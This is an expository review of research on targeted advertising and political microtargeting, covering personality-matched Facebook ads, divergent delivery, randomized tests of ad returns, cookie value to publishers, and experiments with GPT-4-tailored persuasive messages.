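The ad-buying platforms can truthfully claim that their targeting is 123 percent more accurate than chance, although 41 percent of their ads went to the wrong people. Whether targeting is worth paying for depends on the type of ad. The researchers estimated that it added 151 percent to the cost of an ordinary banner ad, more than it added to accuracy, but only 58 percent to the cost of a video ad.

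These results don't carry over to Facebook, which knows a lot about its users from what they have told it. Neumann and Tucker's later study, *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, found that advertisers trying to reach people who make IT decisions for companies did better using first-party demographic data or the context in which an ad appears than using brokers' audiences.

### Ads for introverts and extraverts

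Two of the researchers from the 2013 study later tested whether knowing someone's personality helps to sell them things. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people associated with particular likes. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality data to pick some likes that were popular with extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and others popular with introverts, such as "Stargate".

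The largest campaign was for a British beauty retailer. Designers made five lively ads for extraverts and five quieter ones for introverts, and the researchers aimed both kinds at both groups, all women aged 18 to 40. The second campaign did the same for a crossword app, with openness in place of extraversion. The third, for a mobile game, had only one audience, people who liked similar games. They turned out to be rather introverted, so the researchers compared the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one about winding down after a hard day.

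The paper's abstract reports "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases". Its counts also give the absolute rates:

| Campaign | Matched ad | Mismatched or standard ad | Difference (percentage points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 238 of 1,576,505 (0.0151%) | 152 of 1,553,488 (0.0098%) | 0.005 | 54% |
| Crossword app, installs | 314 of 47,487 (0.66%) | 186 of 36,689 (0.51%) | 0.15 | 30% |
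| Mobile game, installs | 784 of 209,480 (0.37%) | 1,053 of 324,770 (0.32%) | 0.05 | 15% |

In the beauty campaign, the matched ads brought about 53 more purchases per million women reached (95% confidence interval roughly 28 to 78), or one more for every 19,000 women. The retailer might still be pleased, because it paid about £8 in advertising per purchase with matched ads and nearly £13 with mismatched ones. Online ads usually get very few responses, but a large relative increase can still matter to a seller.

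None of the campaigns had a group that saw no ad, so the study can't show how many purchases the ads caused. The first two also lacked a neutral ad, so some of the gap may come from the mismatched ads putting people off. There is some evidence of this in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), where donation appeals written for the wrong demographic group did worse than generic ones. The mobile game campaign, the only one to use a standard ad for comparison, had the smallest relative gain of the three.

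In the crossword test, the ad for conventional people did better than the ad for adventurous people with both audiences, which the totals don't show. Its rate was 0.96 percent, against 0.41 percent for the other ad, among conventional people, and 0.54 percent against 0.48 percent among adventurous people, although the second difference could easily be due to chance.

Kosinski presented the findings as a warning and as proof that the technique works. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, he said he had been warning about the risks for years and that psychological targeting was "not only possible but effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". Unlike the critics who had relied on sales brochures, he could cite an experiment, but it had a serious weakness.

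### Who saw which ad

In a 2018 letter to the journal that had published the study, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook, and not the researchers, had chosen which individuals saw each ad. Researchers now call the problem divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain how it arises, and in the beauty campaign it would have worked like this:

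1. The researchers give Facebook an audience, such as women with "introverted" likes, and two kinds of ad to show them.
2. Whenever one of these women opens Facebook, advertisers compete for the space in an automatic auction. The winner depends on the price offered and on Facebook's prediction of how this woman will respond to this ad.
3. Facebook predicts that different women will respond to the quiet ad and the lively ad, so it shows the two ads to different mixes of women.
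4. The researchers see only total purchases for each ad, which reflect both the ad and the women who saw it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 keen cosmetics shoppers make a purchase, and 5 in every 100,000 other women, whichever ad they see. If keen shoppers are 70 percent of the women who see the matched ad but only 30 percent of those who see the mismatched one, the matched ad will get 15.5 purchases per 100,000 and the mismatched ad 9.5. These rates are close to the real ones, 15.1 and 9.8, even though neither ad in the example is more persuasive than the other.

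Matz and her three co-authors replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their paper had already shown that the pattern held after they adjusted for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender. Braun and Schwartz argue that such adjustments aren't enough, because platforms choose people by traits that advertisers never see. The study's design does give Matz and her colleagues some support, though. For delivery alone to explain the beauty result, Facebook must have shown the quiet ads to keener shoppers among the introverts and the lively ads to keener shoppers among the extraverts. Its system could do that, but this is a more demanding explanation than one ad getting the better audience in both groups.

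Two details in the counts support the critics. In the beauty campaign, women clicked on matched and mismatched ads at the same rate, 0.33 percent, and differed only in what they did afterwards, making 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks on matched ads and 3.0 on mismatched ones. A well-matched ad might put a visitor in the mood to buy, but it is at least as plausible that the two kinds of ad drew clicks from different women. In the crossword campaign, the ad for conventional people reached 18,210 people in the conventional audience, while the other ad reached only 8,926. Unequal budgets could have caused this difference, but so could Facebook's predictions.

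Later studies left little doubt that divergent delivery is common. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) showed that Facebook's delivery can skew who sees an ad in ways the advertiser did not intend. Braun and Schwartz found the same thing when they tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit in 2018. Women were 52.2 percent of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4 percent of those who saw ads for a patrol officer, although the researchers had specified the same audience for both.

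The largest study comes from inside Meta, Facebook's owner. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared one ad set-up with another. Four of the five authors worked for Meta, which gave them access to the data its system uses to choose audiences. The fifth, Brett Gordon, had signed the 2018 letter. In 22 percent of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations on some characteristic. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, the figure was only 0.16 percent, because the same delivery process selects both groups and Meta withholds the ad from one at the last moment.

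Burtch and colleagues don't regard divergent delivery as a fault, since an advertiser wants to know how a campaign will do with Meta's targeting switched on. They also found that researchers can nearly eliminate it by giving both ads the same budget, audience and placement, showing each person the ad about once, and asking Meta to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking out likely buyers. Only 20 past tests met nearly all these conditions, and their audiences were close to balanced. This doesn't prove that delivery produced the 2017 result, but it makes the authors' description of that explanation as "highly unlikely" look too confident.

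### Personality-matched messages written by AI

Researchers can avoid the delivery problem by recruiting people and deciding who reads what. Language models have made such experiments easier to run, because a model can write a version of a message for each personality. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 people and found that personalised messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads were more persuasive when they matched people's personalities, and showed that AI could produce such ads automatically. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*,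 reported in three further studies that warning pop-ups did not remove the benefit of matching.

These results make it more plausible that matching has some effect and that delivery does not fully explain the 2017 results. But an advertiser would usually have to guess the personalities that researchers can measure with a questionnaire. If the benefit of matching rises in proportion to the trait, predictions that correlate with the trait at 0.40 would preserve only about 40 percent of the benefit.

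The evidence on AI-written messages is also mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong generic message. It also describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their decisions to donate to charity. A message that people rate as more persuasive may therefore not change what they do. Newer models may be better at matching messages to people, but they should also write better generic messages, so the benefit of matching could grow or shrink.

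### Accuracy and influence

Researchers can check a prediction against an answer they already have, such as a questionnaire score or a stated party preference, so the 2013 study could establish a lot about likes without a control group. However, even a model that predicted extraversion perfectly would only help researchers sort people correctly before testing the ads.

Sorting people by personality more accurately might make the effect larger. The 2017 campaigns judged each person's personality from a single like, and people with the "introverted" likes were on average only 0.2 standard deviations less extraverted than the rest. Matz and colleagues therefore called their estimates conservative. They may be right, but divergent delivery can create a false effect even when a crude measure of personality hides a real one, and it's impossible to tell from the counts which was larger.

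Kosinski and colleagues warned that software could infer someone's sexual orientation or politics without consent, and that this could threaten the person's freedom or even life. They added that even a wrong prediction could do so. If a hostile government flagged the 43 men in every 1,000 whom the software rated most likely to be gay, the 26 straight men among them would be in the same danger as the 17 gay men.

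## What randomized tests say about commercial ad targeting

An advertiser can withhold an ad from a random group of customers and measure how much less they buy, a comparison that the 2017 personality campaigns lacked. Even then, a large company often can't tell whether the ad paid for itself. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 such tests by big American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. The median confidence interval for the return on that money was more than 100 percentage points wide. A typical result could therefore be consistent with either losing half the money or making a 50 percent profit.

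### A profitable ad that is hard to detect

An earlier version of the study, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical campaign. The ads cost a retailer 14 cents per customer, and the retailer keeps half of every sale as gross profit. To earn a 25 percent return, it needs 17.5 cents of extra gross profit per customer, or 35 cents of extra sales. Customers spend about $7 each during the campaign, so sales have to rise by 5 percent.

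A 35-cent difference in average purchases is hard to detect because most customers buy nothing in a given fortnight and a few spend hundreds of dollars. The standard deviation of purchases is about $75, more than ten times the average. Dividing 35 cents by $75 gives a Cohen's d of 0.0047, less than a quarter of the largest effects in Facebook's emotion experiment.

The t-statistic, the measured difference divided by its standard error, measures how clearly the effect stands out from chance. With n customers in each group, its expected value is d × √(n/2). A retailer that splits 200,000 customers evenly can expect a t of 1.04. Lewis and Rao require at least 1.65, so this retailer would miss the effect about three times in four. With 2 million customers, the expected t is 3.30, and the test would detect the effect about 95 percent of the time.

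But the retailer wants to know whether the ads made money. If the larger test found 35 cents of extra sales, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 to 56 cents, so the retailer could have lost half of what it spent or doubled its money. The ads break even at 28 cents of extra sales, so the retailer has to detect a difference of 7 cents instead of 35. Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, or 50 million customers.

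Only three of the 25 real tests could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10 percent return. Lewis and Rao caution that the results may not apply to small firms or new products. They did much of the work at Yahoo and had moved to Google and Microsoft by 2013. All three companies sell ads, so none had an obvious interest in telling advertisers that they can't know what return they are getting.

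### Customers who were coming anyway

Advertisers who don't run experiments often compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't. The president of comScore, a company that measures online audiences, recommended this method in the Harvard Business Review in 2008 and reported a 300 percent improvement among those who had seen the ads. The method is flawed because advertisers deliberately show ads to likely buyers.

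Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent per person and promotes a product with a $30 profit. It breaks even if it wins one extra buyer for every 6,000 people who see it. They calculate that if the targeted people were already 10 percent more likely to buy, this difference would be 600 times as large as the ad's effect. The figure is right only if they mean 10 percentage points, which is much more than the "very modest degree of targeting" they describe. If 5 percent of people would buy anyway and the targeted group is 10 percent more likely to buy, the difference is half a percentage point, or 30 times the ad's effect. Even that difference would make a simple comparison of targeted and untargeted people misleading.

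eBay found out how much this matters when it stopped some of its search ads. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report a series of field experiments at the company. In one, eBay stopped paying for ads on Microsoft's MSN that appeared when people searched for eBay by name. Clicks from MSN fell by 5.6 percent, but some of that could have been seasonal. Blake and colleagues therefore used clicks from Google, where eBay was still buying such ads, to adjust for the time of year. They concluded that ads on searches for the company's name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who searches for eBay is already on the way there and can click on the ordinary search result.

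Ads on other searches did win business from people who were new to eBay or seldom used it. But eBay spent most of the money on ads for frequent users, whose purchases the ads didn't affect, and Blake and colleagues found that the average return was negative. eBay was already famous, so a shop that few people have heard of might get a much better return.

Experiments on Facebook also show that ordinary methods exaggerate. Brett Gordon, who had signed the 2018 letter about divergent delivery, and his colleagues first examined 15 of Facebook's randomized tests. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) reported that in half of them, the ordinary estimates of extra purchases were off by a factor of three.

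*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether more data about each person would fix this, using 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would buy. One method matched people who saw an ad with people who had been about equally likely to see it but hadn't. The other used machine learning to adjust for differences in people's chances of seeing the ad and of buying. The table gives the median relative increase in each outcome among people who saw the ads.

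| Outcome | Randomized test | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser relying on the better of the two ordinary methods would have thought its ads were nearly five times as effective at producing purchases as they were. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error to missing data about the auctions that determine who sees each ad. Platforms rarely keep this data.

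The randomized column also provides evidence that Facebook ads have some effect. About 60 percent of the results for final steps, such as purchases, were statistically distinguishable from zero. But the gains were tiny in absolute terms. The median campaign brought about two extra final steps for every 10,000 people who saw it. These advertisers had chosen to run experiments, and others may get different results.

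Ordinary methods can also give a platform too little credit, for example by attributing a sale to the search ad that the customer clicked last. Meta now argues this to advertisers. In a 2026 white paper based on 307 studies, it estimated that such methods credit other channels with 31 percent of the conversions that Meta's ads cause, according to PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact*. Meta sells these ads, but its estimate is compatible with Gordon's results because the direction of the error depends on the method.

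### What tracking data add

Many shops put a small piece of Meta's code on their websites that notifies Meta when someone buys something. Meta uses this off-site data to predict who else will buy and shows those people the shop's ad. In principle, Meta could just be finding people who would have bought without seeing the ad.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, tested for this in 70,909 live campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. For a week in late 2021, Meta used 5 percent of each campaign's audience and budget to aim ads at likely buyers, as usual. It used another 5 percent to aim ads at people likely to click, which it can predict from behaviour on its own platforms. In each part, it withheld the ads from a random tenth of people as a control group.

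With off-site data, the median cost of an extra customer was $38.16. Without that data, it would rise 31 percent to $49.93, assuming the median loss of effectiveness. About 90 percent of the estimated changes in effectiveness were losses, and small advertisers lost more than large ones. Per dollar spent, ads using off-site data also brought in more customers who were still buying six months later.

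This is the best evidence that targeting data have value, because it counts the customers that the ads added. The experiment did not compare targeted ads with untargeted ones, and its click predictions still relied partly on off-site data, so removing all such data might do more damage. But the experiment also used a simpler click-prediction system than Meta normally does, which may have exaggerated the loss slightly. Wernerfelt and colleagues left out campaigns with too few sales for Meta's method to work as recommended, and they could not see purchases in physical shops. Two of the four authors worked for Meta during the research, though the company had no right to block the findings.

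Meta has since used AI to improve the ads themselves. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained on the performance of past ads to rewrite advertisers' text. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the model raised click-through rates by 6.7 percent compared with an earlier model. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from a little under 1 percent to nearly 13 percent. The gain was in clicks, which were a poor guide to purchases in the 2017 beauty campaign.

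### What publishers earn from cookies

Third-party cookies are small files that let advertising companies recognise a browser on many sites, which helps advertisers decide what to bid for each ad space on a website. Researchers have disagreed widely about how much this adds to the website's revenue.

At the low extreme, the draft *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) found that in a week of data from one large American media company, a cookie raised revenue from an ad by only about 4 percent, as WARC reported. Three months later, Google published a randomized test by its employees Ravichandran and Korula (2019), *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, which reported that the top 500 publishers earned 52 percent less on average from users without cookies.

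Google's result may be right even though the company profits from tracking, and the two studies differed in more than their funding. Adjusting for differences between users, advertisers and publishers can change the result a lot. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2023), in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, examined 42 million ads on 111 publishers' sites and found that prices were 60 percent lower without tracking, but only 18 percent lower after adjustment. They also suggest that publishers of fashion or sport sites need tracking less than general news publishers, because advertisers can guess readers' interests from the page they are on.

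The newest randomized evidence is closer to Google's figure than to Marotta's. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, by Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, uses an experiment that Google ran under the supervision of Britain's competition regulator, with more than 200 million ads on over 5,000 publishers' sites. In the version published in 2026, removing cookies cut revenue by about 35 percent overall and 66 percent in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. Privacy Sandbox, Google's set of tools for replacing cookies, recovered only about 4 percent of the loss. In the regulator's own results, revenue per ad was about 30 percent lower even with those tools, according to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation gave the Boston University researchers financial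 support.

These tests may overstate what publishers would lose if cookies disappeared for everyone. When only some users lack cookies, advertisers can move their money to users who have them. If nobody had cookies, advertisers would have to spend some of that money on sites without tracking, although they might move some to Meta instead.

Prices also show only what advertisers are willing to pay. Advertisers that judge their ads by how many viewers later buy something will prefer users they can follow, even when the ads made no difference. The study by Laub and colleagues suggests that much of the price depends on this kind of tracking. Access to browsing history, which most users regard as intrusive, added a negligible amount. A revised version, *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, found that most of the value came from having an identifier at all, which lets an advertiser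 limit how often someone sees the same ad and check whether they bought anything.

In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the big advertising platforms lost more than $140 billion in combined stock market value afterwards. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in sales in 2022. Its revenue fell by about 1 percent that year, but it also faced a strong dollar and competition from TikTok, so the fall can't be attributed to Apple alone. Some sales that disappeared from Meta's reports also still took place, because Meta could no longer see many purchases by people who had refused tracking.

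### Why weak ads can support a rich platform

Tracking data can be worth billions without giving anyone much power over people's minds. Suppose a small shop advertises climbing shoes. Nearly everyone who sees the ad will ignore it, but a climber with worn-out shoes who has never heard of the shop may buy a pair. If tracking data helps Meta find 26 such customers for $1,000 instead of 20, the shop will gladly pay more for its ads. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, nearly all of it from ads, so if losing off-site data made advertisers pay a tenth less, Meta would lose some $20 billion a year.

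Doctorow's distinction between finding people and persuading them fits most of these results, but he underrates what finding them can achieve. eBay's frequent users were like his fridge buyers. Wernerfelt and colleagues excluded such customers from their count and still found a substantial benefit. The ads they studied changed what some people bought, perhaps only by telling them about a product they already had a use for.

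An average effect can hide people who are much easier to influence. A betting site's ad that brings in two extra customers per 10,000 viewers may do serious harm if both are trying to give up gambling. Critics worried about such people need evidence about gamblers, which they can't get from a platform's total revenue or an average effect across shoe shops and clothing brands.

### Is online advertising a bubble?

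Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, argued in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that online advertising resembles the American mortgage market before the 2008 crash. Software trades huge numbers of ad spaces in auctions that buyers can't inspect, and many of the ads reach bots or people who ignore them. The companies in the middle earn more by selling more ads, so they have little reason to expose the bad ones. Hwang feared that prices would collapse once buyers noticed, and that much of the free, ad-funded web would collapse too.

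The experiments support Hwang's view that ad buyers know little about how well their ads work. eBay had been paying for useless ads, and Gordon's results suggest that many companies without randomized tests badly overestimate the effect of their ads. Lewis and Rao also found that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if they learn little from the results.

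At $38 per extra customer, an ad is profitable for a shop that will earn $100 from that customer but not for one that will earn $20. The cost per extra customer in Meta's experiment ranged from less than $6 at the tenth percentile to about $242 at the ninetieth. Some advertisers are probably paying too much while others could profitably buy more, so the whole market isn't necessarily overpriced.

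The crash Hwang warned of hasn't come either. Meta's revenue was about $86 billion in 2020 and had more than doubled by 2025, despite Apple's restrictions. Growth alone can't refute Hwang, since prices also rise in a bubble, but his comparison with mortgages is weak. Banks had borrowed heavily against mortgages and sold them on to one another, so losses spread from one bank to the next. An ad is used up as soon as someone sees it, and a disappointed advertiser can spend less next month. eBay's results had been public since at least 2014, and they didn't lead advertisers in general to cut back on online ads.

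## Survey experiments on tailored political messages

Campaigns can't observe a change of mind the way shops can observe a purchase, so researchers usually test tailored political messages with survey experiments. They recruit thousands of people online and randomly assign them to get a general message about a policy, a message chosen or written to suit them, or no persuasive message. A few minutes later, everyone answers the same questions about the policy. Comparing each message's group with the group that got no persuasive message gives that message's incremental effect. The benefit of tailoring is the tailored message's effect minus the general one's. Because the researchers control who sees each message, divergent delivery can't distort the comparison.

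### When tailoring can pay

Tailoring can pay only if the best message differs from group to group. Suppose a campaign for a new railway line has one message about cheap fares and another about lighter traffic, and that half the voters are young and half are old. In this invented example, the messages raise support by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Message | Young voters | Old voters | Everyone |
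|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fares | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Lighter traffic | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Best message for each group | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If everyone must get the same message, the campaign should choose the one about cheap fares, which adds 4 points on average. If it can send the traffic message to old voters instead, it gains 5 points in both groups, so tailoring adds 1 point. But if the traffic message moved old voters by only 2 points, the cheap fares message would be best for both groups, and tailoring would add nothing, even though young voters respond to cheap fares much more strongly than old voters do.

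The benefit looks larger when researchers compare tailoring with something worse than the best single message. In the example, picking one of the two messages at random for each voter would add 3.5 points on average, so tailoring seems to be worth 1.5. The campaign could get a third of that gain by dropping the weaker message. Sending each group the wrong message would add only 2 points, so comparing matched with mismatched messages would show a benefit of 3. *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, a study of five anti-Biden ads from 2020, compares people shown the ad that a model predicted would suit them with people shown a random ad, so its estimate of the effect of targeting includes the gain from avoiding weaker ads.

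A campaign also has to know who is young. If it guesses correctly three-quarters of the time, its tailored messages add 4.25 points on average, and it loses most of the benefit of tailoring. If it guesses correctly less than two-thirds of the time, it would do better to send everyone the message about fares.

Finally, the campaign has to find out which message suits which group. It can rely on a theory, such as that introverts prefer quiet ads, or test many messages on many people. Harukawa (2021) used test results to match ads to people because this method doesn't depend on a psychological theory being right. *What's at stake in political messaging?*, an MIT thesis, likewise concludes that existing theory is an unreliable guide to choosing messages, but that randomized tests can distinguish strong messages from weak ones.

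### How much the effects of ads vary

Political scientists have long suspected that the small average effect of campaign ads hides large effects on particular people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed representative samples of Americans either a current campaign ad or a car insurance ad. They ran 59 experiments on 49 campaign ads, with 34,000 people.

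On average, an ad moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in 20 changing their rating by one point. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 2.1. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from candidates about as well as ads from outside groups. Whether the viewer lived in a battleground state also made little difference.

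Coppock and colleagues estimated how much the true effects varied, after allowing for chance. The standard deviation between experiments was 0.07 points for favorability and 2 percentage points for voting intentions. They call this variation small, and it does exclude huge effects, but 2 points is large compared with the average effect of 0.7 points. If the estimate is right, an ad one standard deviation better than average would move voting intentions by 2.7 points, almost four times the average effect. This would give a campaign a good reason to test its ads and run the best one everywhere. Tailoring would be justified only if the ranking of the ads also differed between groups of voters.

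The evidence on differences between groups is less clear. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads (0.11 points of favorability) than to pro-Republican ads, which had no detectable effect on them. Republicans responded weakly, and about equally, to both. When the researchers divided people by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the effects on favorability varied more than chance would explain. For voting intentions, they originally reported that chance would produce at least as much variation 96 percent of the time. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the figure to 9.6 percent. That still isn't strong evidence of differences, but the original figure made voters' responses look far more uniform than the data justified.

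The experiments also show how researchers could come to believe in complicated theories about what makes ads persuasive. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on favorability, readers would have seen one large success, one large failure and two smaller failures. Theorists could easily have explained each by the content of the ad or the state of the campaign that week. But when all 59 results are considered, chance is enough to explain most of the differences.

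Coppock and colleagues didn't measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, so they can't rule out that ads work differently on people who differ in these ways. They also found that the effects of professionally made ads for well-known candidates varied little. Ads about less familiar policies, or ads written for different audiences, might vary more.

An ad may even push some groups away from the view it promotes. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which targeted ads had changed Republicans' beliefs about climate change. The effects differed most by party, ethnicity and age, and were negative for some people. A campaign can gain by not showing an ad to the people it backfires on, even if it has no better ad for them.

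### A targeting rule learned from data

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested tailoring under favorable conditions. Their two-stage experiment, run in 2022, used ads supporting an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, and ads opposing a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

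1. More than 23,000 people each watched one video ad about one of the policies, or read only basic information about it, and then gave their opinion.
2. The researchers identified the ad that worked best on average. They also trained a machine learning model to predict which ad would work best on a person with given traits.
3. More than 5,000 new people saw the best single ad, the ad the model chose for them, a random ad or only the basic information. The researchers varied how many traits the model could use, from one to four.

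Testing the model on new people was essential because, like SCL's models, it could have fitted chance patterns in the original data and made tailoring look more effective than it was.

Targeted ads were about 70 percent more effective than the best single ad, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023). If the best single ad had raised support by 3 points, targeting would have added about 2 more. The benefit differed greatly between policies. On immigration, the targeted ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, according to a summary of the study by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. But Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that only the targeted ads clearly moved opinion on immigration, whereas even random ads did so on basic income. The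 doubling on immigration is therefore less impressive, because the best single ad's effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

Another experiment by Tappin and colleagues gave the campaign more freedom by letting it choose which issues to raise with each person, with the aim of moving opinion to the left. The tailored choices were slightly less effective than showing everyone one well-tested ad, even though voters care about different issues. They were clearly more effective than broadcasting untested ads.

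Using more traits didn't help in the first experiment either. A model given one trait, such as a person's party, chose ads as effectively as models that also used traits like age and moral values. Other traits may make little difference to which ad works best for a person, or the differences may be hard to estimate because they are small. Suppose 1,000 people see an ad and rate a policy on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the researchers split them into two equal groups, each group's average has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. With four traits that each have two values, there are 16 groups of about 60 people, and the margin is over 7 points, which is larger than most ads' effects. A model can reduce this problem by pooling information between groups, but it still needs far more data to estimate which ad works best for elderly, religious, conservative women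 than for Republicans.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", but the article's headline was that it does. Rand meant that targeting by additional traits brought no further benefit, while the headline referred to the benefit of choosing ads by at least one trait. This report counts choosing an ad by someone's party as microtargeting, but campaigns have long known which party many voters belong to. SCL's boast of 5,000 data points per adult was about additional traits, which brought no benefit in this study.

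Rand also pointed out that political campaigns lack the purchase data that Facebook uses to keep adjusting its targeting. A campaign seldom learns how an individual voted, so it has to pay for surveys instead, and it may have to test its ads again when the issue changes.

### Messages that GPT-4 wrote for one person

A language model can write a new message for each reader, so many ads don't have to be made in advance. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this with GPT-4, then the best model available to the public. They asked 8,587 Americans for their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement.

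GPT-4 then wrote about 200 words in favor of one of four positions. For some people, it wrote a general message without any information about them. For others, it received between one and nine of their answers and instructions to adapt its arguments and tone without revealing that it had the information. A third group got messages tailored to wrong answers, and a control group got no message. The table gives the increase in support for each position over the control group, in percentage points.

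| Issue | General message | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The general messages did better on average than the tailored ones, although the difference could be due to chance. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the benefit of tailoring from about −3.6 to +0.9 points. This rules out a gain as large as the one Tappin and colleagues found, which would be more than 4 points here (70 percent of 6.2), but a gain of half a point is still possible.

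On NATO, correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by almost 5 points, so GPT-4 had clearly made some use of the personal data, but the general message did better than both. A study with only the two tailored groups would have reported a large benefit from tailoring. On digital privacy, messages written for the wrong kind of person worked as well as correctly tailored ones, which casts doubt on the apparent benefit of correct tailoring.

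Each additional trait given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. No single trait was more useful than the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for these positions may appeal to most people. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have represented different groups' beliefs inaccurately or stereotyped their members. The last two explanations concern the model's abilities, which could improve. Tappin and colleagues chose their best message after testing it on thousands of people, while Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4's own attempt at a generally persuasive argument. The second standard was easier to beat, but the tailored messages in that study still did not beat it.

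Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had found benefits from personality-matched messages, warned against treating this result as proof that AI can't make personalisation work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, noting that they had tested one model and one way of instructing it, and that they expected their result to be a lower limit on what language models could do. Results from OpenAI's model of July 2023 are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do with someone's personal data.

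### Tailored messages against conversations

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailoring with another way to make a message more effective, which is to get people to think about it. Psychologists expect people to change their minds more, and for longer, when they work through an argument instead of just reading it. In May 2024, the researchers ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on how teachers handle politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways:

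- It wrote a single general message.
- It wrote a single message tailored to the person's background and views.
- It held a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case.
- It held a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which the interviewer asks questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

Argyle and colleagues expected the methods to work better in that order. Most moved opinion by between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. Even when GPT-4 argued its case in conversation and had people's background information, it was not clearly more persuasive than the general message.

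The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. If the general message moved opinion by 3 points, they would probably have detected a 70 percent gain from tailoring, but not a 20 percent gain. Even the smaller gain would be worthwhile for a campaign that can generate tailored text almost for free.

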